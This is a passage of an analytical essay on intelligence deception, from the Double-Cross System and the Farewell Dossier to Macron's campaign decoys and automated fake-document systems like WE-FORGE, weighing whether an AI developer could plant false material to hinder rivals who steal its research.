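An AI developer feeding false material to a hacker would see which files the hacker opens and copies, but could not tell whether the rival had believed a false result, filed it away or seen through it. MI5 would have been in roughly the same position if it could have confirmed that its agents' messages arrived but could not read what the Germans wrote to one another. A government with its own spies or codebreakers might find out more, which is one reason to doubt that a company could run such an operation alone.

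Even with this advantage, the British were lucky. In early 1941 Arthur Owens, one of their first double agents, said he had confessed to his German controller in Lisbon that he worked for MI5. MI5 shut down his case and expected the Germans to suspect every agent connected with him, but the Germans went on trusting the others. Jan Willem ter Braak, a Dutchman whom the Abwehr had dropped by parachute in late 1940, lived in Cambridge for about five months without MI5 finding him, then ran out of money and shot himself. If he had succeeded, the Abwehr would have had an independent source to check the false ones against.

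It is still unclear why the Abwehr was so easy to fool. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, part of a sceptical history of the double agents, argues that such complete success calls for close scrutiny of how MI5 managed them. Garbo's message of 9 June, for example, took about two hours to send, and a real spy would have been afraid to stay on the air that long. A common explanation is that Abwehr officers owed their standing to their agents and had little wish to expose them. If that is right, the Double-Cross System succeeded partly because of a weakness in the Abwehr that another intelligence service might not share.

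### Which maxims rest on evidence

In 1980 the CIA's research office and a contractor, Mathtech, tried to separate sound advice about deception from lore. Their study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, set out ten maxims, some much better supported than others.

The best-supported principle is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change it. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) collected well over a hundred military operations from 1914 onwards, and the CIA study drew on his data. He found that deception seldom failed to produce surprise, and that good deceivers worked with their victims' expectations. Laboratory experiments also support the principle. In 1975 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them made-up scores, and then admitted that the scores were fictitious. Students given high scores still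 rated themselves as better at the task than those given low ones.

Whaley's success rate is less trustworthy than the psychological evidence. Deceptions that failed because the enemy never noticed them are unlikely to appear in anyone's memoirs, so his collection probably leaves out many failures. His cases are also battles, in which commanders had to decide within days, whereas a laboratory that steals a design can take months to examine it.

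Another maxim is that deceivers should save a trusted channel until the stakes are high. A mathematical model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod supports this. Each use of the channel risks exposing it, so a deceiver who uses it for a small deception may lose the chance of a larger one later. The reasoning is sound if the deceiver can recognise a high-stakes occasion when it comes, which the model cannot guarantee.

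The study named a further maxim after R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at Britain's Air Ministry. It holds that deception gets harder as the target gains channels that the deceiver does not control. If three independent channels each have a 30% chance of exposing a lie, the lie survives all three only 0.7³, or about 34%, of the time. But a target can also dismiss an accurate channel. In 1944 the Germans asked their agents where the V-1 flying bombs were landing in London. Most were falling short, so Jones suggested that the agents report the places where bombs had flown too far, together with the times of bombs that had fallen short. The Germans would then think the short ones were overshooting and would have no reason to lengthen the range. This kept the bombs falling on the southern suburbs. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that showed correctly where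 they fell, but according to Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), the Germans decided that the agents were reliable and the radio measurements must be wrong.

The advice to make the target work to get false material rests mostly on anecdotes. In 1943 British officers left a corpse with false invasion plans off the Spanish coast, and the Germans, who had to go through Spanish contacts to see the papers, believed them. Later that year the British ambassador's valet in Turkey walked into the German embassy and offered photographs of genuine secrets for cash, and the German foreign minister suspected a trick. These stories fit the advice, but nobody has counted the cases in which a target obtained something easily and believed it anyway. The study's advice to watch for feedback, and its warning that a deception can hurt the deceiver's own side, also come from experience rather than measurement.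 They are still sensible precautions, because ignoring them could ruin an operation and following them takes little effort.

### Deception on networks

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay applied this tradition to computer networks in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They argued that the internet favours deception, which is available to both sides, whereas many writers had held that it favours attackers. A hacker gets in by deceiving people and machines, for instance by logging in as an employee with a stolen password. Once inside, the hacker depends on what the defender's machines display and has few independent ways to check it. The more valuable and complicated the target, the longer the hacker must stay hidden there, and the more chances the defender has to plant something false.

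In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) has since extended the argument to intelligence in general. He argues that the complexity that helps hackers deceive their victims also creates room for counterdeception and self-deception. He also argues that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on a capable secret organisation and on institutions that leave themselves open to deception. The Abwehr, with its faith in its agents, would be a good example of such an institution.

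Healey (2026) questions the claim that attackers and defenders enjoy the same advantages in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a review of Lindsay's book, arguing that four case studies of elite state operations cannot support a theory of all cybersecurity. In 2025, the fastest quarter of attackers extracted data within 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before, which leaves defenders hardly any time to arrange a deception. Most organisations also concentrate on fixing software flaws rather than on deception. Healey suspects that defenders benefit from new technology later than attackers do.

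Healey nevertheless accepts Lindsay's conclusions for high-end operations against well-defended targets. A foreign service that spends months inside a leading AI developer is running that kind of operation, so the general dispute matters less here. The 72-minute figure is another reason to plant false material, like canaries, before anyone breaks in.

### The decoys in Emmanuel Macron's campaign

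In 2017, hackers were sending deceptive emails to the staff of Emmanuel Macron, then a candidate for president of France. His digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, did not think he could keep all the hackers out. "We created false accounts, with false content, as traps," he said, according to The Independent. The campaign did this on a large scale so that the hackers would have to verify what they stole.

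The decoys did not prevent the theft. On 5 May, two days before the final vote, somebody released 15 gigabytes of stolen data, including 21,075 emails, according to Atlantic Council/IRSEM's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*. Macron's staff immediately announced that the leak contained fakes. According to CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*, this announcement gave the intruders the "kiss of death", and Mahjoubi's boasts about planted forgeries forced WikiLeaks, which had publicised the leak, to distance itself from it. France's electoral commission also urged the press not to comment on the leak before the vote, and most outlets complied, so the decoys were not solely responsible for limiting the leak's effect.

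It is also unclear how many decoys there were. emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* (2017) points out that Mahjoubi's accounts of what the campaign had faked varied, and that he had earlier said the hackers had definitely failed. Claiming that some documents are fake takes almost no work compared with making fakes in bulk. In this case the claim alone may have been enough, because the thieves wanted to publish the documents and newspapers could not easily tell which were genuine. By contrast, a rival that steals a technical recipe in order to use it can test the recipe by trying it.

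### Generating false versions of a technical document

Researchers have automated the production of fakes for thieves of this second kind. Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019), in *FORGE*, described a system that takes a real engineering document and generates many false versions, so that whoever steals the collection has to work out which one is true. FORGE needs an ontology, which is a structured map of the concepts in a field, and for many fields nobody has built one. Its successor, WE-FORGE, does without. Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, explain how it works:

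1. The defender collects thousands of documents from the same field, and software learns from them which words appear in similar contexts.
2. The software groups related words together, so that one solvent might share a group with other solvents.
3. It ranks the nouns in the real document by how important they are to it, and picks candidates for replacement from the fairly important ones.
4. It chooses the words to change and their substitutes together. A substitute has to be close enough in meaning to be believable and far enough away to make the document wrong.
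5. It varies the changes from one fake to the next, and the document's author can overrule any of them.

The team tested the fakes on ten computer science patents, each hidden among twelve false versions. Ten graduate students in computer science read all thirteen versions and named the three most likely to be real. Their first choice was a fake 69% of the time. They put the real patent first 31% of the time, about four times the rate expected from guessing, and in their top three 52% of the time. Online workers without specialist training put it first only 23% of the time. When those workers judged chemistry patents, they chose WE-FORGE's fakes about twice as often as an equal number of fakes from the older FORGE.

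The fakes fooled trained readers more often than not, but training helped. The students spent only about 20 minutes on each set of thirteen and had no laboratory or colleagues to consult. An intelligence service can give specialists a month, and can now have AI models compare every version with the published literature.

Later researchers have tried to make the fakes more convincing. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) criticises WE-FORGE for replacing only nouns and ignoring the words around them, and instead uses a language model to fill in the altered passages. In *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues choose replacements partly by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context.

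All these methods mix true material with false, as MI5 did, so they give away some of the truth. A thief who roughly knows what a document should contain will discard anything that lacks the expected terms. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) therefore suggests that a fake should share about 70% of its words with the original. WE-FORGE leaves the most important words unchanged, because replacing them would make the fakes easier to detect. Every fake then reveals the real document's subject, which may be very useful to the thief if the secret is that a certain approach works at all.

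### What it costs a thief to check

Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers* quotes V. S. Subrahmanian, who developed WE-FORGE, on its purpose: "Inflict pain on those stealing from you." The pain comes from checking each version and perhaps investing in some that lead nowhere. Suppose a thief steals ten recipes for a new material, nine of them false, and can test a recipe only by making it, at $2 million a time. If the thief tries them in random order, the true one is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the average number of tests is

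(1 + 2 + … + 10) ÷ 10 = 5.5.

At $2 million per recipe, that comes to $11 million. The true recipe alone would have cost the thief $2 million, so the fakes add $9 million. They also add doubt, because if the thief's engineers sometimes botch a sound recipe, they may throw away the true one and keep trying others.

A cheap test removes most of that cost. If a simulation costing $50,000 per recipe exposes eight of the nine fakes, the thief spends $0.5 million on simulations and then needs an average of 1.5 full tests, for a total of $3.5 million. Careful reading can also reduce the number of full tests. With thirteen versions in random order, a thief would need seven on average. If the thief spent 20 minutes reading and then tested the versions in the order the students ranked them, followed by the rest at random, the average would fall to about 4.8, saving more than $4 million.

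The thief can also compare the versions. By default, WE-FORGE makes four fakes and replaces each chosen word in at least two of them. If it replaces a word in exactly two, the true word remains in three of the five versions, and the thief can often recover it by picking the most common word at each point. A defender can prevent this by changing the word in every fake, but this makes the fakes less like the original.

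A second source of information is even worse for the defender. A stolen email that mentions the right furnace temperature, or an employee who knows which recipe the factory uses, could eliminate all nine fakes. The thief's bill then falls to $2 million, plus whatever the employee wants. This is the first condition again, and it matters more as the fakes improve, because a thief who cannot pick out the real recipe by reading has a stronger reason to recruit somebody.

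The calculation also assumes that the thief starts testing. If the recipe is worth $8 million to the thief, the thief may give up rather than spend an expected $11 million, and the fakes will have protected the secret before the thief spends anything. If it is worth $100 million, the thief will pay the $11 million and still profit greatly. A state in a hurry can test all ten recipes at once for $20 million and lose no time. Fakes therefore work best for secrets of moderate value that are expensive to test.

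This scheme depends less on belief than the Double-Cross System did. It works even if the thief knows that nine recipes are false, as long as the thief cannot tell which nine. But a thief who knows that will keep looking for the true one, whereas the Germans who believed Garbo had no reason to keep looking.

### The defender's own staff

A fake good enough to deceive a rival's engineers can also deceive the defender's own. Suppose a company keeps nine fakes beside each of its sensitive documents, and its staff open those documents 50,000 times a year. If they mistake a fake for the real document once in 10,000 times, they make five mistakes a year. If each mistake costs $2 million, as much as one of the thief's failed tests, the company loses $10 million a year, even if nobody steals anything.

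FORGE and WE-FORGE put a code in every document, which authorised staff can check with a private key to find the real version. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) applies a similar idea to a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts that a language model searches before it answers. The owner adds false facts and attaches an encrypted label to every entry, and software with the secret key removes the false entries after each search. A thief who copies the store without the key gets the true and false facts together.

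The key that identifies the fakes is the weak point. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account may see what that employee sees, with the fakes already filtered out. Staff also copy paragraphs into emails and repeat figures in meetings without the identifying code. An internal AI system trained on the company's unfiltered files will learn the false results along with the true ones.

A network intruder reads the same files as the staff. If the defender puts fakes among working documents, employees will sometimes use them. If the fakes are in a folder that employees never visit, an intruder who has been watching for months may notice that nobody opens it. MI5 largely avoided this problem because its false reports went out by radio and post, and British planners did not have to work from the same papers.

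## The Farewell Dossier and the doctored technology fed to the Soviet Union

According to two former officials, the United States slipped flawed machinery, computer chips and designs to Soviet spies who were stealing Western technology in the early 1980s. The goods went straight into the spies' supply channels, so American engineers were unlikely to use them by mistake. Much of the story depends on the account of Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and defence. He proposed the operation and later judged it a great success.

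### Line X and Colonel Vetrov

In 1970 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T to gather scientific and technical knowledge from Western laboratories and factories. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, collected this knowledge. *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss's 1996 article in the CIA's journal, describes how they joined the trade and scientific delegations that the two superpowers exchanged during the détente of the 1970s. American officials knew or suspected that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation worked for Soviet intelligence. A visitor to a Boeing plant put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

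In 1974 Weiss ran the study that led President Nixon to ban the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries, so Soviet engineers had to build their own or copy stolen ones. He and a few colleagues suspected an organised campaign of theft but had only anecdotal evidence, and the officials who set priorities for US intelligence were not interested.

The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated what Line X brought in. In 1981 he began spying for the DST, France's domestic security service, which called him Farewell. He handed over papers in a Moscow market by swapping shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a history in the journal of an association of former US intelligence officers. Weiss counts 4,000 documents, while Oleson counts about 4,000 pages. The papers named more than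 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA had the material by August. Weiss read it that autumn and concluded that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, and that the Soviet Union was largely basing its research on the West's.

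### The unfilled orders

The most useful part of the dossier for anyone planning a deception was the list of what the KGB still wanted. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public paper whose figures evidently came from Soviet documents, explains how items got onto such lists. A ministry that needed a Western product or document sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which coordinated weapons development. The VPK set a priority and a maximum price, then assigned the request to the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence) or another collector. Requests often named the firm that had the item, and sometimes the person.

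One request was for technical documents on three models of IBM computer, none older than 1974. Another was for the memory unit of a cruise missile's computer, because Soviet engineers were having trouble making a reliable one. The VPK approved more than 50,000 roubles, or about $140,000 at the time, for papers on the control system of the American space shuttle. Each year the ministries reported what they had received and how much research it had saved them.

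With this list, the CIA could have an altered item made to order and leave it where the KGB was already going to look. The list also showed where Soviet engineers were weakest, and a ministry that couldn't build a reliable memory unit would probably struggle to spot a flaw in someone else's. Most importantly, each item already had a customer waiting with a budget for it. MI5 could learn from German questions what Germany did not know, but the VPK's requests also showed who would use each item and what for.

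Even so, much of what the Soviets stole went unused. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that they acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year for this programme, and used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents in military research. If they used altered items at the same rate, a doctored chip had about a one-in-two chance of reaching a Soviet project, and a doctored report about one in five.

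### The altered goods

In January 1982, Weiss took his proposal to William Casey, the director of the CIA. He suggested that American sources supply Line X with the products it was looking for, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it. The CIA ran the operation abroad, the FBI handled the domestic side, and American companies helped to prepare the goods.

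According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence. Weiss also says the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected.

Thomas Reed served with Weiss on the NSC. In *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), an extract from his memoir *At the Abyss*, he says the chips would pass the tests that Soviet factories ran on delivery and then fail from time to time in service. Oleson, drawing on the historian Derek Leebaert, adds that the president of Texas Instruments let Soviet agents intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. The doctored machine worked normally for a few months before malfunctioning.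 Choosing a tester was shrewd because it might also have spoiled the checks on other chips.

The CIA lost its best source of feedback almost at once. Around the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. He went to prison, and the KGB later discovered his spying and had him shot. By Reed's account, the shipments began within a few months of Reagan's approval, so they probably started after Vetrov's arrest. He had been reading the evaluations of everything Line X stole, and could have reported which altered items passed inspection and which aroused suspicion. Britain's deceivers had similar insight into the Abwehr for most of the war. Weiss doesn't explain how anyone in Washington knew that output had fallen at a Soviet tractor factory.

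### From feeding to expulsion

The operation ended in expulsions after Casey sent his deputy to Europe to tell allied governments about Line X. By Weiss's count, they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and sources. Oleson gives a higher total, reporting that France expelled 47 Soviet officials, other countries expelled about 150 Line X officers, and the KGB hurriedly withdrew another 200. Reed says that the United States and its allies finished shutting down the network in 1984 and 1985.

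Deception and expulsion were therefore stages of one operation. Western governments could have used the names in the dossier to expel the officers in late 1981. They waited, which kept the channel open for the altered goods, and later used the names to expel the officers and close it.

Meanwhile Line X went on stealing genuine technology. Soviet industry estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter, stolen in the same period or earlier, had saved it about five years' work on a radar, worth some $55 million in research. Nobody has published a comparable figure for what the altered goods cost the Soviet Union, so it is impossible to say whether the delay was worth the losses.

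The expulsions may also have done less damage than Weiss thought. He wrote that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover", but in September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the programme had fully met more than 3,500 requirements in 1976–80 and would pass 5,000 in 1981–85. The five-year total could have risen despite a sharp fall at the end, and officials who wanted tighter export controls had reason to stress the threat. Successful deceptions would also have raised the Soviet figures, because a ministry that had accepted an altered chip would have counted it as a requirement met.

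### Would exposure have mattered?

Weiss told Casey that the United States could not lose, because the operation could "succeed even if compromised". If a double agent revealed the plan, he argued, the Soviets' suspicion would probably lead them to reject everything Line X had collected, including the sound goods.

A ministry that learns some of its stolen goods are bad can use them anyway, test them first or throw them all away. Suppose that a sound item saves the ministry 10 units of research, an altered one costs it 40, and 5% of items are altered. Using everything untested is then worth, on average,

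0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 per item.

If a test costs 1 unit and catches every flaw, testing everything is worth

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

A ministry that throws everything away gains nothing, so it does better to test its goods and keep stealing. It then loses 1.5 units to the deception for each item that would otherwise have been worth 10.

Without a test, rejecting all the goods would make sense only if the altered share exceeded 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. With the cheap test, it would have to exceed 90%. The number of altered items is still secret, but even 300 a year would have been only 3% to 5% of the hardware the Soviets were acquiring.

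Rejection is even less likely if the collector has little else to rely on. If a sound item is worth 100 units because the ministry can neither make it nor buy it, the 20% threshold rises to about 71%. So Weiss's two policies conflicted here. The ban on selling advanced computers made Soviet ministries more likely to use whatever Line X brought them, which helped the deception while it stayed secret. But the ban also made the ministries less able to give up stolen technology once they knew some of it was false.

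Weiss's argument is stronger if testing is expensive. The ministry can catch a chip that passes inspection and fails months later only by running it for months. If that costs 9 units instead of 1, testing is worth only 0.5 per item, so the ministry will use the goods untested and lose 2.5 units per item. The ministry also doesn't know the true share of bad items, and a frightened official may guess 50% when it is 3%. Soviet managers took the blame when their factories broke down, so caution might have seemed safer to them than a good average result.

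So exposure would probably have caused the Soviets extra testing and delay, a smaller gain for the United States than the general rejection of the goods that Weiss predicted. It would also have warned the KGB that somebody had leaked its requirements, which was a serious danger to any source still in place. Weiss didn't account for that danger when he claimed that the United States "could not lose".

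The deception came close to being exposed. The Pentagon published details of the VPK's requirements in 1985, and *Aviation Week* reported on the false technical data in 1986. Reed says that the Soviets discovered the deception in 1985 and could not tell which of their equipment was sound, but Weiss says that nobody ever detected it. William Safire, a columnist who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a 2004 column reprinted in the Taipei Times that the suspicion stopped or delayed the work of thousands of Soviet technicians and scientists, but he named no source for this. The VPK's annual evaluations from the later 1980s would be much better evidence, if a historian could obtain them.

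According to Weiss, French President Mitterrand came to believe in 1985 that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share its secrets, and dismissed the head of the DST over it. Oleson gives a different reason for the dismissal, that Mitterrand blamed the DST's chief for press leaks meant to embarrass the president.

### The pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about the operation, that sabotaged software made a pipeline explode, comes from Reed's memoir. Weiss's article, published eight years earlier, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. Reed writes that the Soviet Union wanted software to control the pumps and valves of a new pipeline from Siberia, and that the KGB sent an officer to steal it from a Canadian company after the United States refused to sell it. American intelligence, forewarned by the dossier, worked with the Canadians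 to hide a Trojan horse in the software, meaning harmful code inside a program that otherwise works. The software ran the pipeline well for a while, then reset the pumps and valves to create more pressure than the welds could bear.

Reed says the 1982 explosion was large enough for American satellites to detect, and that the air force's intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, equal to 3,000 tons of TNT. Air defence staff feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry.

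Reed worked at the NSC that year, so he may well remember an alarm. But he had no direct part in the operation, and he drew on Weiss's unpublished notes for the rest. He says nobody wrote memoranda about the project because intelligence officials distrusted the NSC's new computer system. He told The Washington Post that the CIA had approved publication, according to the Post report reprinted in The Moscow Times as *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. That shows the agency did not object to the story, which is much weaker than confirming it.

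Soviet veterans denied that the CIA had caused the blast. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Siberian region of Tyumen in 1982, said a gas pipeline had exploded that April about 50 kilometres from the city of Tobolsk, but he blamed bad construction. He said workers had laid the pipe through marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. On a warm day it stretched and rose out of the swamp, and in the cold that night it shrank and snapped. The flames set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away.

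Pchelintsev said that nobody was hurt, that crews rebuilt the damaged sections in a day, and that the pipes supplied the Russian city of Chelyabinsk rather than Western Europe. He knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. A former KGB officer has an obvious motive to deny that the KGB stole sabotaged software, but his account is specific, and an ordinary accident is a simpler explanation than the sabotage Reed describes. Even if the CIA caused the fire Pchelintsev describes, it interrupted one city's gas supply for a day, whereas Oleson's article puts the losses from the explosion in the billions of dollars.

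The dates are also a problem. Safire put the explosion in June 1982, Reed said it was in the summer, and the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) placed it around Halloween. Reed also said that the Trojan horse took effect four or five months after installation. For an explosion in June, the Soviets would have had to install the stolen software by about February, within weeks of Weiss's meeting with Casey and, according to Reed's timetable, before the shipments began. An explosion in April would leave even less time, and only the Halloween date leaves enough.

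The pipeline Reed describes was built to carry gas from the Urengoi field to Western Europe. *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, a post by a strongly partisan blogger, says that this line carried no gas until January 1984, and that a French company, Thomson-CSF, held the contract for its control system. If that date is correct, Reed's story cannot be right as he told it. An explosion on another line remains possible, since Pchelintsev's pipes also carried gas from Urengoi.

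Later researchers have not found the missing evidence. By 2013 the National Security Archive, a research group that gets American documents declassified, had found no primary source or government record of the explosion and had filed requests for some. Thomas Rid, a scholar of conflict on computer networks, noted in 2012 that no press report from 1982 confirmed it and judged the evidence too thin to prove sabotage by software. In 2020 Alex French published a long investigation of Weiss's career in Wired. Schneier on Security's *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), a security expert's note on the article, says the campaign "may or may not" have caused an explosion, if there was one.

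French (2020), in *The Secret History of a Cold War Mastermind*, seems to have used a long unpublished account of the operation that Weiss had given to friends. If so, Weiss's article, Reed's memoir, Safire's column and much of French's article all rely on Weiss, and their agreement adds little evidence. Oleson, who wrote the most recent history, accepts that the deception was real and devastating but calls the details of the explosion less certain. He also revised his article to comply with the CIA's redactions, so the agency evidently still considers some of the story secret.

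The most likely explanation may be that people connected a real pipeline fire, or a satellite alarm that Weiss explained away, with a real programme of sabotage, but this is also unproven. Until someone produces a record from the time, the explosion is poor evidence that doctored technology can cripple a rival, and the rest of the operation has to be judged without it.

### How the case fares against the five conditions

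The CIA controlled only part of the channel. It had the list and the officers' names, but Oleson reports that about half of Line X's material came through East European services, especially those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The GRU and the Soviet trade ministry were also collecting. Weiss hoped to control only part of what Line X took. Any of the other collectors might have brought home an unaltered copy to compare with an altered item.

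It is plausible that the Soviets believed the doctored technology was genuine, but this is largely assumed. Soviet ministries trusted stolen Western technology enough to plan research around it, and according to Oleson, the KGB answered complaints about faulty goods by insisting that they were the best the West had. But Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the Soviets checked their secret purchases thoroughly. Oleson also reports that two Americans who spied for Moscow, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, warned the KGB that something was wrong. However, his source is an online documentary, and Ames did not start selling secrets until 1985, when most of the operation was over.

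The evidence is strongest for the third condition, that the rival acts on what it takes. The Soviet Union was requesting these products, paying for them and using about half of the hardware. But this evidence covers stolen technology in general, and no public record traces an altered item from the CIA to a Soviet factory.

Weiss's word is almost the only evidence for the fourth condition. He lists plants that were disrupted but doesn't say for how long, or what the Soviets learned from the parts that worked. His notes cite a popular book and a conversation with a former head of NASA, perhaps because secrecy rules kept him from citing anything better. The Soviet shuttle is an awkward example because it made a successful unmanned flight in 1988, whatever NASA had thought of the design.

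Deceiving the Soviet Union also harmed Americans. *Aviation Week* reported in 1986 that the Pentagon had spent more than two years publishing false performance figures for fast microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps missile defence. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* observed that this deceived the American public and Congress as well as Moscow. In 1993 four former officials alleged that the missile-defence project had rigged a test in 1984 and misled both Congress and the Soviets, according to Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*. Congress's auditors later found that the project had a plan to deceive the Soviets, but that the plan had not affected that test.

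The danger to Soviet civilians is harder to assess. *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*, published in The Moscow Times, accused the planners of "ghoulish indifference" to whether the explosion killed no one or thousands. If Rid's doubts are justified, the explosion never happened. But Weiss also claimed that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants, where a fault can poison workers and people living nearby, and he did not mention any attempt to find out whether anyone had been poisoned.

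## When doctored technology helped or warned its target

The fourth condition, that acting on the material costs the rival more than the true content helps, is hard to meet because a convincing fake is mostly true. (An AI developer that plants a false research result faces the same difficulty.)

A fake can also help a rival even if it contains nothing true. A government that believes its enemy has solved a problem has a reason to work harder on it, and may succeed. Nobody knows whether Soviet engineers learned anything useful from the altered goods of the Farewell operation, but critics of several other American deceptions have argued that the enemy learned something from them or worked harder because of them.

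### Nerve gas and germ weapons

In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, to meet a Soviet officer in Washington, who recruited him as a spy. Cassidy worked for the FBI throughout the operation, which was code-named Shocker and lasted 23 years. The journalist David Wise reconstructed the case in *Cassidy's Run* (Penguin Random House, 2000).

Cassidy later worked at Edgewood Arsenal, the army's chemical weapons centre in Maryland. The FBI and the army gave him genuine papers on nerve agents to pass to Moscow, and mixed in false ones that claimed a breakthrough with a new agent. American chemists had abandoned this agent because they could not turn it into a usable weapon. The planners hoped Soviet chemists would waste years on it.

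Wise argues that the plan may have backfired. Soviet chemists who thought the Americans had succeeded had reason to keep trying when their own experiments failed, and the genuine formulas may have given them a better starting point. The Soviet Union later developed Novichok, a family of extremely powerful nerve agents.

Wise's account of what Cassidy handed over is much better supported than his suggestion about its effect. The Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme, with capable chemists who would have looked for stronger agents anyway, and no published Soviet record shows anyone working from Cassidy's papers. Two FBI agents died during the operation, which also drew out ten Soviet spies, including a professor at the University of Minnesota. A double agent with less dangerous papers might have drawn out the same spies.

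Even a small chance of leading a rival to a real discovery can outweigh the benefit of wasting its resources. Suppose a false claim leads a rival to spend 100 units on research it would otherwise have skipped, and a real discovery would do the defender 3,000 units of harm. The deception then does more harm than good on average if the research has more than a one in thirty chance of producing such a discovery. Chemists who set out to make one substance sometimes find a different one, so the planners could not rule out a discovery just because their own agent had failed.

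Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). He asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets after President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. By his account, it used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States, among other channels, to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued.

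The timing fits Garthoff's account, since the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons the following April and violated it from the day it came into force in 1975. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also give Garthoff some support in their history of the Soviet programme. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, and that this belief "may have led" to the massive expansion of the anthrax programme.

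But Soviet leaders had other reasons. The programme was already decades old, and a small group of scientists did much to keep it going. The treaty left out on-site inspection, so cheating was easy. Many Soviet officials would probably have doubted Nixon's announcement even without Polyakov's reports. As with Fortitude, the false reports fitted what the target already suspected, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

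### Flawed plans for Iran

In the late 1990s the CIA prepared to give Iran authentic-looking but unworkable plans for a firing set, a component of a nuclear weapon. The agency's cables about the operation became public in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2015), a court filing. They describe the aim as sending the Iranians "down blind alleys, wasting their time and money".

Two Russian engineers helped. One had worked on such components and described a Russian design to scientists at an American national laboratory, who built a working copy and then added flaws to the plans. The other, code-named Merlin, was to deliver the flawed plans to the Iranians while posing as a middleman who wanted money. CIA officers discouraged him from thinking the design was flawed.

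In early 1998 the laboratory tested the fake on a second team of its own experts, without telling them about the sabotage. After three months the team had found and fixed enough of the flaws to make a version work on a laboratory bench, and never suspected that anyone had tampered with the design. The team had not tried to build the component into a weapon, where the laboratory expected the remaining flaws to cause repeated failures. The CIA found the result encouraging. It reasoned that Iranian engineers who got the component working on a bench would gain false confidence, then blame their own inexperience when the next stage failed.

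That may be right, but the later failures were a prediction. The test team confirmed only that skilled people could repair part of the design fairly quickly.

A laboratory engineer, "Walter C.", later testified that the team had found only about 25% of the flaws, according to Courthouse News. Suppose a design contains 20 flaws and a reviewer has a 25% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is practically zero, and the chance of finding none is only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). A heavily corrupted design is therefore very hard to repair completely and almost certain to look faulty to somebody. In case someone noticed the flaws, the CIA had prepared a cover story that the designer had misremembered some details.

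### What Merlin noticed, and what Iran did

James Risen, a New York Times reporter, made the operation famous in a chapter of his book *State of War*, calling it possibly one of the most reckless operations in the CIA's modern history. By his account, Merlin looked at the plans in a San Francisco hotel room in 1998 and within minutes told the officers, "This isn't right." He later put a letter in the package that warned the Iranians of a flaw. According to Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up*, experts told Risen that Iran already had nuclear blueprints from a Pakistani scientist and could compare the two sets, find the flaw and learn from the rest.

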